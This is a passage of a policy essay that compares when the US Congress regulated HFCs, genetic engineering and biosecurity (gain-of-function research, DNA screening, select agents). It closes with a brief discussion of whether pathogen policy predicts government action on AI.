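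The three senators reached a deal that September. According to a summary from AHRI (2020), the trade association for makers of air conditioners and refrigerators, the changes were generally minor and mostly addressed concerns from smaller users of HFCs. The final law also barred new state restrictions for five years. Congress passed it on December 21, 2020, as part of a bill that combined government funding with Covid relief. The half of the package that contained the AIM Act passed 92 to 6 in the Senate and 359 to 53 in the House (Congressional Record, *Daily Digest*, 2020). These votes are weak evidence of support for the HFC rules, since voting against the rules also meant voting against Covid relief.

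The AIM Act requires an 85% cut in the production and consumption of HFCs by 2036, measured against a baseline mostly from 2011 to 2013. It also lets the EPA restrict HFCs in particular kinds of equipment. Congress enacted this binding limit while it was stalled on gun control, which refutes the strong form of the inference. But the law was easy for a gridlocked Congress to accept, because leading producers wanted it and the companies that opposed parts of it won concessions.

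### The Kigali vote

The Senate still had to consent to the Kigali Amendment, the 2016 addition to the Montreal Protocol. Delay carried a commercial risk because, from 2033, parties to the amendment must ban trade in HFCs with countries that have not ratified it. Connecticut Public (2022) reported that Republicans who supported the amendment talked about business, while Democrats talked about the climate.

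The Senate voted 64 to 30 to end debate on September 20, 2022, and consented to the treaty the next day by 69 to 27 (Congressional Record, 2022). Every Democrat present voted yes, while Republicans split 21 to 27. Treaties need two-thirds of the senators voting, or 64 in this case, so the treaty would have failed if six of the Republicans who voted yes had voted no. Barrasso, who had made the deal on the AIM Act, voted no. So did Mike Lee and Dan Sullivan, although Carper credited them with an amendment the Senate had just adopted, which declared that China is not a developing country.

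The drop from 83–0 to 69–27 roughly measures how much harder the politics had become. Kigali added a list of chemicals to the same treaty, and much of industry again supported it. But HFCs are a climate problem, and climate had become a party issue. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, celebrated the vote by pairing it with the Inflation Reduction Act, which had passed a month earlier without any Republican votes. Such praise makes it harder for Republicans to support the next treaty of this kind, as Lee's theory of party competition would predict. Even so, senators risked little by opposing Kigali, since the AIM Act was already in force.

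### What the EPA changed in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has weakened the HFC rules without asking Congress to repeal them. In March 2025 the EPA announced that it would reconsider its 2023 limits on HFCs in specific kinds of equipment. It published the final changes in *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) on May 26, 2026, and they took effect on July 27. The table gives the limits as global warming potential, the heat a gas traps compared with the same mass of carbon dioxide.

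| Equipment | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket refrigeration | Limit of 150 or 300, depending on the system | Limit of 1,400 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
| Cold storage warehouses | Limit of 150 or 300 | Limit of 700 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
| Cooling for semiconductor manufacturing | Compliance by 2026 or 2028 | Compliance by 2030 |
| Home air conditioners made or imported before 2025 | Deadline for installing them | No deadline |

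The EPA calls the AIM Act "inherently inflationary" and estimates that the changes will save equipment owners $56 million a year through 2050. The agency did not estimate the monetary cost of the harm from extra HFC emissions. On the day the rule came out, it also proposed to exempt some transport equipment from leak-repair requirements, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (2026).

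The EPA could loosen these limits because the AIM Act gives it discretion, stating that it "may" restrict HFCs by sector. Congress wrote the percentages for the overall phase-down into the statute, so the EPA cannot relax them by rule. They require a 40% cut now, 70% from 2029, 80% from 2034 and 85% from 2036. If supermarkets use more HFCs under the same national cap, less is left for everyone else. HARDI (2026), which represents distributors of heating and cooling equipment, warned its members that the extra demand would probably lead to new restrictions later. Delegating decisions to the EPA helped Congress pass the law, but the delegated parts have been the easiest to undo.

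Courts have so far supported the statute. On August 1, 2025, a federal appeals court unanimously rejected a claim that Congress had given the EPA too much discretion over who may produce and import HFCs, according to the law firm Sidley (2025). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the looser limits in a petition for review on July 20, 2026.

Congress's 2025 budget law took back the unspent part of $38.5 million for carrying out the AIM Act, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). But by April 2026 Congress had made no formal attempt to repeal the act, according to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*, and Trump had not withdrawn the United States from the Kigali Amendment. The five-year limit on new state rules ended in January 2026, so states can again fill gaps that the EPA leaves.

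### Why carbon dioxide was different

Congress has never passed a comparable limit on carbon dioxide, the main greenhouse gas. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 to oppose any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from new commitments. The Kyoto Protocol, agreed that December, exempted developing countries, and no president submitted it to the Senate. In 2003 the Senate rejected John McCain and Joseph Lieberman's proposed cap on emissions by 55 votes to 43. The House narrowly passed a broader cap in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 relied mainly on subsidies to cut emissions, and Congress has since reversed many of them.

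Sunstein's explanation is that the United States compared its own costs and benefits. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer put the likely American cost of Kyoto at $325 billion, with a range from $91 billion to $852 billion depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. Without adjusting for inflation, $325 billion is about 15 times the estimated cost of the Montreal Protocol, and influential studies found that the benefits to Americans would be far smaller than the cost. The 1997 vote fits this account and was not gridlock, since both parties agreed that the treaty was a bad deal.

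Sunstein admits that two treaties are too few for general conclusions. In a published exchange on the article (2008), Daniel Magraw objects that the comparison plays down real differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis is not a reliable method. Cost estimates also varied so widely that legislators could find one to support almost any position. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration estimated that Kyoto would add $70 to $110 a year to a family's energy bill, while an industry-funded study put the loss at $2,700 per household.

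Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), on which Sunstein draws heavily, gives more weight to people and institutions. Parson credits the 50% cut mainly to American officials who took an extreme negotiating position and held it for months against growing opposition. He also stresses expert assessments, which narrowed the scientific dispute and later showed how quickly each industry could switch to substitutes. On this account, a rule can change how much it costs to comply. The aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, and the protocol cost less than expected.

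The two explanations are compatible, since having substitutes within reach helped officials hold out for a strict treaty. Neither relies on gridlock over familiar issues. The Congress of 2019–2020 limited HFCs but not carbon dioxide, and its gridlock on guns can't explain the difference. A few companies made HFCs, and several of them had replacements to sell. Carbon dioxide comes from nearly every part of the economy, and coal and oil producers had no substitute that would let them keep their business.

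## Genetic engineering

HFCs and carbon dioxide come from different industries, so many things could explain why Congress limited one and not the other. Since the 1970s, Congress has had several disputes over techniques for reading, copying and altering DNA. These allow a closer comparison because they involve much the same science but had very different results. The ratings in the table are rough.

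| Subject | Partisan salience | Complexity | Outcome in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research | Low | High | No statute, but funding rules and older laws served as substitutes |
| Human cloning | High, because of abortion | High for the science, low for the moral question | No ban |
| Stem-cell funding | High, because of abortion | High for the science, low for the moral question | Two bills passed, both vetoed |
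| Trials of embryo editing | Moderate | High | One-year ban, renewed in each spending law since fiscal 2016 |
| Genetic discrimination | Low | Moderate | Statute in 2008, after 13 years |
| Labels on engineered food | Low | Moderate | Statute in 2016 |

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Bacteria that take it up can copy it and may produce the protein it codes for, such as human insulin. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumor virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She gave up the experiment after another biologist warned that the bacteria might spread cancer genes through the population (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

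In 1974 Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told them to leave out military uses and the engineering of human beings because these topics might obscure the technical discussion. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that the scientists were making public policy in private. According to *Germ Line Gene Editing*, two Republicans cosponsored Kennedy's 1975 bill for a commission to study such research, but it failed.

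The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar principles in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory containment, the strictest of which required airlocks and protective clothing. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their federal funding. Other federal agencies adopted the same rules, but companies that paid for their own research did not have to follow them.

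Some local governments also acted. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments for seven months. In February 1977 it let them resume under standards that Time's *Doomsday* describes as only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

Members of Congress introduced 12 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, according to Donald Fredrickson, then director of the NIH. They disagreed little about the safety rules. Burke Zimmerman wrote in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo for a House subcommittee, that the White House, the NIH, the relevant subcommittees and most scientists thought the guidelines were sound and should apply to everyone. Congress could therefore have made the existing rules binding without mastering the biology.

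Several other disagreements stopped the bills. Kennedy's 1977 bill would have set up a national commission of 11 members, six of them not biologists. Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that one microbiologist complained the bill gave lay people too much authority. Many of the scientists who had raised the alarm now thought they had exaggerated the danger. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, 137 people at a conference in June 1977 signed a letter to Congress against the bill, and that autumn Kennedy stopped supporting it.

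The House tried a simpler bill in 1978, which would have made the guidelines binding on everyone for two years, with fines of up to $5,000. The dispute then turned to whether federal rules should override local ones. Universities wanted one national standard, and Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* describes intensive lobbying by Harvard, which had resented the Cambridge moratorium. Environmental groups and Kennedy wanted towns to be free to set stricter rules. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982) records that one bill in each chamber cleared its committee but neither reached the floor.

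Party conflict had little to do with Congress's failure to pass a law on genetic engineering. Democrats held the White House, the House and 61 Senate seats, and the leading sponsors on both sides of the dispute over whether federal law should preempt state and local rules were Democrats. Congress was also able to legislate on uncertain science, since it gave the EPA its power over CFCs in 1977. But many of the biologists who had warned about genetic engineering had withdrawn their warnings, while the chemists who warned about ozone stood by theirs. Most laboratories also already followed safety rules. The issue was not very partisan, but that was not enough to produce a law once it was no longer urgent.

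### Guidelines and old laws as a substitute

The lack of a statute counts as a regulatory failure, but the guidelines were a fairly good substitute in the laboratory. *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*, a National Academies chapter from the mid-1980s, reports that many companies followed them voluntarily. The NIH also relaxed them repeatedly as evidence accumulated, and by then nearly 90% of recombinant DNA experiments were exempt. Congress would probably have loosened a statute more slowly. But Fredrickson admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that even the guidelines went almost unchanged for their first two and a half years, because the NIH had not included a procedure for revising them.

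The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* notes that three decades of research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen. This is little evidence of how well the guidelines worked. If most of the experiments were harmless, as biologists came to believe, they would have been harmless without rules. Compliance was also imperfect. Yi mentions that the University of California, San Francisco, breached the rules during the race to clone the insulin gene. A voluntary system might do worse with a dangerous technology, a problem that also arises with rules on dangerous pathogens.

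The NIH guidelines were less suited to products and outdoor tests. In 1983 activists sued the NIH for approving a field test of bacteria altered to reduce frost damage to plants. A federal judge blocked the test and any further releases, and an appeals court later ruled that the NIH had to prepare an environmental assessment. The EPA also claimed authority over the test, and some companies were bypassing the NIH committee and applying directly to the agencies that would regulate their products.

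In June 1986, the Reagan administration divided responsibility among federal agencies in the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. It said existing laws already gave the agencies most of the power they needed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would oversee engineered drugs and foods, the EPA pesticides and certain microbes, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) crops. Existing law worked well when a new product resembled an old one. In 1982, for example, the FDA approved insulin from engineered bacteria under ordinary drug law, only four years after scientists first produced it.

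Older laws fit some genetically engineered products badly. Fogelman notes in a law review article that the Federal Plant Pest Act applied only to organisms that harm plants, and that the Toxic Substances Control Act's definition of a chemical might not include a living organism. In 2011 the USDA decided that it could not regulate a herbicide-resistant Kentucky bluegrass because its developer had engineered it without using a plant pest. In December 2024 a federal court threw out the USDA's 2020 rules for engineered plants, and the older rules came back into force.

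Experts have differed on whether this calls for a new law. In 1989, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, saw no need for legislation to coordinate the agencies. The National Academies' *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017) discusses gaps and overlaps that could arise as agencies apply the old statutes to future products. The Coordinated Framework is still in use after 40 years, so it was at least workable, but it left Congress with little reason to write a better law.

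### Cloning, stem cells and embryo editing

When Congress turned to human embryos, it faced the kind of question that Baltimore had kept out of Asilomar. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Cloning replaces the nucleus of an egg with one from an adult's cell. If a human egg treated this way develops into an embryo, a doctor could in principle transfer it to a womb, or researchers could extract its stem cells, which can grow into any tissue. Extracting them destroys the embryo.

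Almost every member of Congress opposed cloning a baby, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for research. One proposal would have banned creating any cloned embryo, and another would have banned only the attempt to start a pregnancy. Members who regarded an embryo as a person thought the narrower ban was worse than no law, because it would allow scientists to create embryos as long as they later destroyed them. The broader ban seemed worse than no law to members who hoped the research would lead to treatments for diabetes or Parkinson's disease. As in the Senate example with 100 senators, each side could block the other's bill.

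The House passed a broad ban on human cloning by 265 votes to 162 in 2001 and by 241 to 155 in 2003, but the Senate voted on neither bill. In 2007 the House rejected a narrower ban by 213 votes to 204. No federal statute specifically prohibits human cloning, although members of both parties agreed on the main point.

Abortion took over the issue because it gave legislators a simple question about a subject few of them understood. Members did not need to know how nuclear transfer works to have a view on whether an embryo is a person, and most had already taken a public position on that question. Activists on both sides were organized and tracked votes. Leaders did not have to invent a position for their supporters to copy, as they do when a party cue spreads. This explanation fits the General Social Survey results, in which liberals and conservatives differed over stem cells but not over engineered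 food.

Stem-cell funding followed a similar path, except that the obstacle was a presidential veto. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal money to research on cell lines that already existed. Congress passed a bill to loosen the limit in 2006. The Senate vote was 63 to 37, with 19 Republicans in favor. Bush vetoed the bill, his first veto as president, and the House vote to override, 235 to 193, fell about 50 votes short of two-thirds. He vetoed a second version in 2007, and President Obama removed the limit by executive order in 2009. Neither bill would have been a regulatory success as defined, since both expanded funding, but they show that legislation with some support in both parties can still stall when the president opposes it.

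In 2015, Chinese scientists reported that they had edited human embryos in the laboratory. Since fiscal year 2016, Congress has banned clinical trials of embryo editing through a rider, a provision attached to a spending bill. A company that wants to test a drug on people must apply to the FDA, and it may normally start 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA to spend money on receiving an application for research that creates or modifies an embryo with a heritable genetic change, so the 30 days never begin and the trial can never legally start. The rider also blocks a technique for preventing inherited mitochondrial disease, which Britain allows under license.

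In 2019 a House subcommittee led by Democrats left the rider out of its bill. The full committee restored it by voice vote on June 4, according to Wagner's *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*. Six months earlier, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of gene-edited twins. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that the committee's chair, Nita Lowey, disliked the blanket ban but accepted it. Sanford Bishop, who had removed the rider, said it would provide safeguards until the committees responsible for the policy acted. Congress has passed no separate law since then, and FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* reports that the fiscal 2027 spending measure for the FDA again includes the rider.

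Congress passed the rider, a binding limit on a technology, but did not pass the cloning bans. The rider had three advantages over the cloning bills, none of which depended on better understanding of the science. It was part of a must-pass bill, it expired each year, and it did not restrict privately funded laboratory research on embryos, so members of Congress who supported such research could accept it. Its weakness is that it allows no exceptions, so the FDA cannot even judge whether a particular trial would be safe.

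### The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act

Genetic tests also raised the worry that employers or insurers would use the results against healthy people. Rep. Louise Slaughter, a Democrat from New York, introduced the first version of a bill to stop this in 1995. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act became law in May 2008. It forbids employers to use genetic information in hiring, firing or promotion, and forbids health insurers to use it to refuse coverage or charge healthy people more.

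The bill passed the Senate 95 to 0 and the House 414 to 1, so the delay needs explaining. American Medical News (2008) attributes part of it to the small number of tests available at first. Laboratories could test for about 300 diseases in 1995 and more than 1,500 by 2008. More people therefore had something to fear, which helps explain Congress's interest. The growth in testing doesn't explain the final five years of delay, because the Senate had already passed versions of the bill 95 to 0 in 2003 and 98 to 0 in 2005.

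House Republican leaders had never brought those Senate bills to a vote, and business groups had opposed them. Democrats won the House in the 2006 elections, and Slaughter became chair of the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the floor. The House passed the bill 420 to 3 in April 2007. Many Republicans who voted for it had served in the earlier Congresses, so the change in who set the agenda mattered more than any change of opinion.

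Tom Coburn, a Republican from Oklahoma, then delayed the bill in the Senate with a hold, a notice that a senator will object to taking up a bill without a lengthy debate. He supported the principle but feared that companies that insure their own workers could be sued twice for the same conduct. The Nation's *Banning Genetic Discrimination* called Coburn the only senator still blocking the bill. The sponsors changed the text to separate claims against employers from claims against health plans, and Coburn lifted the hold in April 2008.

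The law also placed little burden on those it regulated. Roberts's *Preempting Discrimination* notes that Congress passed it though there was no history of genetic discrimination to correct, so few employers had a profitable practice to give up. The law does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, where a test result could matter greatly to the insurer. Wilson's theory would predict this pattern, since companies had little reason to keep fighting a narrow law.

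A broad immigration bill had failed in the Senate in June 2007, during the same Congress. This counts against the strong form of the inference, as the AIM Act does. But the long delay also shows that near-unanimous support helps little while one chamber's leaders, or a single determined senator, block a bill.

### Labels on engineered food

Genetically engineered food was controversial, but voters did not divide over it by party, and a state law led to the push for a federal one. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on food made with genetic engineering, starting July 1, 2016, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for each product. Food companies that sell nationally did not want to print separate labels for a state of about 625,000 people, or for any other state that passed its own rules.

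The industry first asked Congress to block state laws and leave labels voluntary. The House passed such a bill in 2015 by 275 to 150, but in March 2016 it got only 48 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. As Vermont's deadline approached, some large companies began labeling their products nationwide. Senators Pat Roberts, a Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Democrat, then agreed on a compromise in which companies accepted mandatory disclosure and critics of engineered food lost the state laws. It passed the Senate by 63 to 30 and the House by 306 to 117, and President Obama signed it four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

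Universities had wanted preemption in 1978 for much the same reason and failed to get it. By then Cambridge had adopted rules close to the NIH's, so the universities could manage without a federal law. The food companies faced fines starting on a fixed date, which gave them a reason to accept a rule they had opposed for years. State laws on HFCs put similar pressure on manufacturers before the AIM Act.

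The 2016 law required the USDA to write a national standard for disclosing "bioengineered" food. Companies can choose words on the package, a symbol, or a digital link such as a QR code. The law exempts restaurants and very small manufacturers. It counts as a regulatory success, but a mild one, because it restricts no product and overrides state labeling rules that could have been stricter.

The USDA's rule exempted highly refined foods, such as sugar and oil from engineered crops, if tests could not detect modified genetic material in them. Retailers and consumer groups sued in 2020 and mostly lost in the trial court, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Provisions of USDA's Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule*. On October 31, 2025, a federal appeals court reversed much of that result, holding that a food can contain modified material even when a test fails to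 find it. The USDA may still set a minimum amount below which a food doesn't count as bioengineered, according to Covington's *Ninth Circuit Invalidates USDA's Exemption for Highly Refined Foods* (2025). The court also rejected the rules on QR codes and text messages because a USDA study had found that many shoppers would struggle to use digital links.

In August 2026 the trial court ordered the exemption and those digital options to end on January 1, 2028, refusing the government's request to keep the digital options until 2029. In *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule*, Begley and Schultz (2026) advise food companies to prepare for new labels even if the USDA has not finished its replacement rules by then. Sarah Zimmerman (2026) reports in *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling* that chips, sodas and other products made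 with refined corn oil or sugar may need the labels. Congress had defined bioengineered food in the statute, so the USDA could not narrow the definition by rule, whereas the EPA had been able to loosen its HFC limits that way.

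## Biosecurity

Congress never made the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA law, but it did pass binding rules for the pathogens most useful to terrorists. Between 1996 and 2006 it passed four laws on biological threats, three of them with almost no opposition. Covid-19 later killed millions of people, but Congress has since let parts of one of those laws lapse and passed no general limit on risky pathogen research. The subject was about as complex in 2002 as in 2022, so complexity cannot explain the change.

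### Laws that followed attacks

In 1995 an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by mail using a false letterhead. Prosecutors could charge him only with fraud, because no law stopped a private person from owning the bacteria. The following year Congress told the health department to list the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and to regulate their shipment between laboratories. Laboratories that already held these agents did not have to report them.

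Weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and to two senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Five people died, and a Senate office building stayed closed for about three months. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 extended the rules on shipping select agents to cover possessing them. Every laboratory that holds one must register with the government, and people who work with them must pass a federal background check. The health and agriculture departments decide what belongs on the list of select agents, so members of Congress did not have to evaluate each one.

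| Law | Main provision on biological threats | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, 1996 | Rules for shipping select agents | 91–8 | 293–133 |
| Bioterrorism Act, 2002 | Registration and background checks | 98–0 | 425–1 |
| Project BioShield Act, 2004 | About $5.6 billion over ten years for vaccines and drugs with no commercial market | 99–0 | 414–2 |
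| Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, 2006 | One federal office to run medical preparedness and response | Unanimous consent | Voice vote |

The votes against the 1996 act had much more to do with death-penalty appeals than with pathogens. The 2006 act created the office now called the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026) traces the three later laws to September 11, and the 2006 act to Hurricane Katrina as well.

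Only the select-agent rules count as a regulatory success, because BioShield and the preparedness act spend money and organize agencies rather than regulate. The rules are a clear success because they bind private laboratories as well as federal grantees and are still in force. Their costs fell on a few hundred laboratories, and no industry depended for its profits on possessing anthrax without registration.

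Congress passed biosecurity laws while it was gridlocked on gun control and immigration. It let the federal ban on assault weapons expire in September 2004, two months after it passed BioShield. In 2006 the Senate passed a broad immigration bill that the House never took up, and that December the same Congress passed the preparedness act without a recorded vote.

### The preparedness law lapses

Congress renewed the preparedness act in 2013 and 2019, but its core authorities expired in 2023, after the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress had already shown limited interest in preparing for another pandemic when Democrats dropped about $30 billion for preparedness from President Biden's main spending plan before it became the Inflation Reduction Act. One campaigner, replying to *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, said the lobby for the money had enough allies in the administration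 to get it proposed but too little public support to protect it.

The renewal became a party fight over drug shortages. In July 2023 a House subcommittee approved the renewal bills along party lines. Democrats objected that the bills did nothing about shortages, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA (2023)). Axios (2023) reported that Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed far-right Republicans for blocking new FDA powers to deal with shortages, and it described no dispute about pathogens.

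*The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* (Murphy, 2026) attributes the slow progress partly to the size of the bill, which covers stockpiles, hospitals and drug development, among other things. A large bill gives each party more provisions over which to make demands. In December 2024, leaders of both parties put the renewal into a year-end spending package. Elon Musk and President-elect Donald Trump attacked the package, and House leaders cut it down, dropping the renewal. Must-pass bills had helped other measures through, but this one tied the renewal to a dispute over the rest of the package.

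On November 24, 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, introduced another renewal bill. *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), a press release from Trahan's office, says the lapse has created uncertainty for health agencies and for the companies that supply emergency drugs. The bill will die when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it by then.

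Annual spending laws have limited the damage from the lapse by keeping most of the programs running. Expiry dates make cautious legislators more willing to vote for a rule, but the lapse shows the risk of needing another vote to renew it. The select-agent rules have no expiry date, and they survived the same years of party conflict without another vote.

### How pathogen research became a party issue

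Scientists usually do gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous, to learn how a pandemic might start. For years the government oversaw this research through grant decisions. In 2014 the Obama administration halted federal funding for some of these experiments (Zimmer and Anthes, 2025, *The New York Times*). The White House issued guidance for a new review system in January 2017, days before Obama left office. That December the health department adopted a framework under which a panel would weigh the risks and benefits of the most worrying proposals, and the NIH lifted the funding pause.

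A Democratic administration imposed the pause and a Republican one ended it, the reverse of what the parties' later positions would suggest. Wain-Hobson's *Sun goes down on dangerous Gain of Folly research*, an essay for a group that campaigns against such experiments, describes the pause as "quietly lifted". The whole period was fairly quiet. Before Covid, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, the argument took place in scholarly journals and Washington agencies, in largely technical language.

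Covid-19 first spread in Wuhan, a Chinese city whose virology institute studied bat coronaviruses and had received American money through an NIH grant. The virus's origin therefore affected which officials people would blame. If it had escaped from the institute, the fault lay with China and perhaps with the American health agencies that had funded some of the institute's work. If it had come from animals, Trump's handling of the outbreak would get more of the attention. Trump promoted the laboratory theory in the spring of 2020, and many Democrats and scientists dismissed it as an attempt to shift blame. In 2021 Sen. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's infectious-disease institute, argued in televised hearings over whether the Wuhan grant had paid for gain-of-function research. How someone defined that term, which only specialists had cared about before,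 became a sign of which political side they were on.

The abortion dispute had affected cloning policy in a similar way, but in that case the parties already disagreed on the moral question. The pandemic's origin is a factual question, and the evidence was too thin to settle it. American intelligence agencies reached different conclusions, most of them with low confidence. The parties could still agree on measures that did not depend on the answer. In March 2023, for example, Congress passed a bill to declassify intelligence on the origin, with no votes against it in either chamber.

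Congress also passed a narrow limit in December 2022, when a spending law barred the health department from funding foreign research on potential pandemic pathogens in "countries of concern", a category meant chiefly for China. The law also told the White House to review its oversight policy, which led to a stricter framework in May 2024. Broader bills have not passed. Paul's Risky Research Review Act would set up an independent board that could block federal funding for dangerous experiments. A Senate committee with a Democratic majority approved it in September 2024, so partisanship had not entirely prevented cooperation on the subject, but the bill did not become law and Paul introduced it again in 2025.

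Trump replaced the 2024 framework before it had fully taken effect. His executive order of May 5, 2025, suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a new policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the promise of stronger oversight but warned that the loosely defined pause could weaken the country's defenses.

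The permanent version came more than a year later, on July 20, 2026. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), agencies may not fund research that meets the policy's definition of dangerous gain-of-function work. An independent board must review borderline projects before an agency funds them. A scientist who fails to recognize and report prohibited work can lose access to federal life-science funding for up to five years. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research.

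Microbiologists' professional society objected that the policy's broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Some scientists who want tighter rules also found the wording vague (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026).

The ban works through grants, so, like the old NIH guidelines, it doesn't bind institutions that take no federal money. They are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would take a statute. The ban is therefore a substitute for regulation by the definition used here, and the next president can revoke it as easily as Trump revoked the last policy. Partisan attention may have produced a rule that is stricter but less secure than any that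 came out of the technical debate.

### DNA screening and the BIOSECURE Act

Two other measures have stayed out of the partisan dispute. To keep dangerous sequences away from people who should not have them, companies that make DNA to order for laboratories can check each order against a list of worrying sequences and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily for years, but federal law does not require it.

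Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes a "rare convergence" behind screening, in which both parties have national security concerns and the industry wants a legal requirement. Suppliers have a reason to want one, since those that screen carefully have to compete with companies that don't. Hopkins also lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles, along with the risk that the industry will capture the rules.

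The executive branch has again acted first. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the White House issued a national screening policy on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's 2025 order. From October 2027, anyone spending federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that use a government-tested screening system. The policy also requires benchtop machines that make DNA to refuse any job that a verified system has not authorized. Privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen.

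Bipartisan bills in both chambers, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would close that gap, and major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole market. Neither bill had passed by mid-November 2026. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and aims for enactment early in the next Congress, which would require new bills. An earlier screening bill, introduced in 2023, expired without passing. Screening has low partisan salience, and the companies that would bear its costs support it. Those conditions helped get HFC limits through Congress, but HFC producers also faced a growing set of state laws and a treaty with trade penalties. DNA suppliers face no comparable pressure, and the new policy may reduce it further by covering the buyers that matter most to them. Legislative proposals are plentiful. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) includes a 15-page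 appendix of ideas for legislation on biosecurity and AI.

Congress did pass the BIOSECURE Act, which stops federal agencies from buying equipment or services from certain foreign biotechnology companies, mainly Chinese ones, and from contracting with firms that use them for federal work. The House passed an early version in September 2024 by 306 votes to 81. That version named five companies, including a contract manufacturer that planned a plant in Worcester, Massachusetts. The city's Democratic congressman, Jim McGovern, objected that Congress had given the companies no fair process. The Senate did not take up the bill, and negotiators left it out of that year's defense bill. A revised version without the company names went into the next year's defense bill, which Trump signed in December 2025. The revised version gave the White House budget office a year to publish the list of companies.

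BIOSECURE is only partly a regulatory success. It binds contractors, but it restricts who may sell a technology to the government, not what anyone may do with it. More relevant here is that Congress passed it in a defense bill. Congress used another defense bill to create the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, whose members include legislators from both parties. In April 2025, the commission called for at least $15 billion over five years to keep the United States ahead of China. Together with the 2022 limit on research funding, these measures suggest that Congress still legislates on biotechnology fairly readily when the target is China, though it has been much slower to restrict American laboratories.

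### From pathogens to artificial intelligence

Soares's argument that a world unable to ban gain-of-function research after Covid would not restrain AI has become a common reply to people who expect an AI accident to make governments act. Part of the argument is now out of date. When he wrote *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* in October 2022, the American government was still funding the research. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay asked whether restrictions within a year would change his estimate. The federal suspension came two and a half years after the essay and the lasting ban nearly four years after, well within the six to ten years that campaigners usually allow.

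Soares can still reply that his test was worldwide coordination, and an American funding ban falls far short of that. But he also presented the failure as evidence about governments "in their current form", and the American government did not have to change much to adopt the ban. He had considered whether policy depends on how senior the sensible advisers are, and doubted that they had much effect. The ban is some evidence that they do. Jay Bhattacharya, a critic of the research, became director of the NIH in 2025 and had promised stronger oversight at his confirmation hearing. He got the post under a president who had made Covid a campaign issue, though, rather than by slowly earning the trust of officials.

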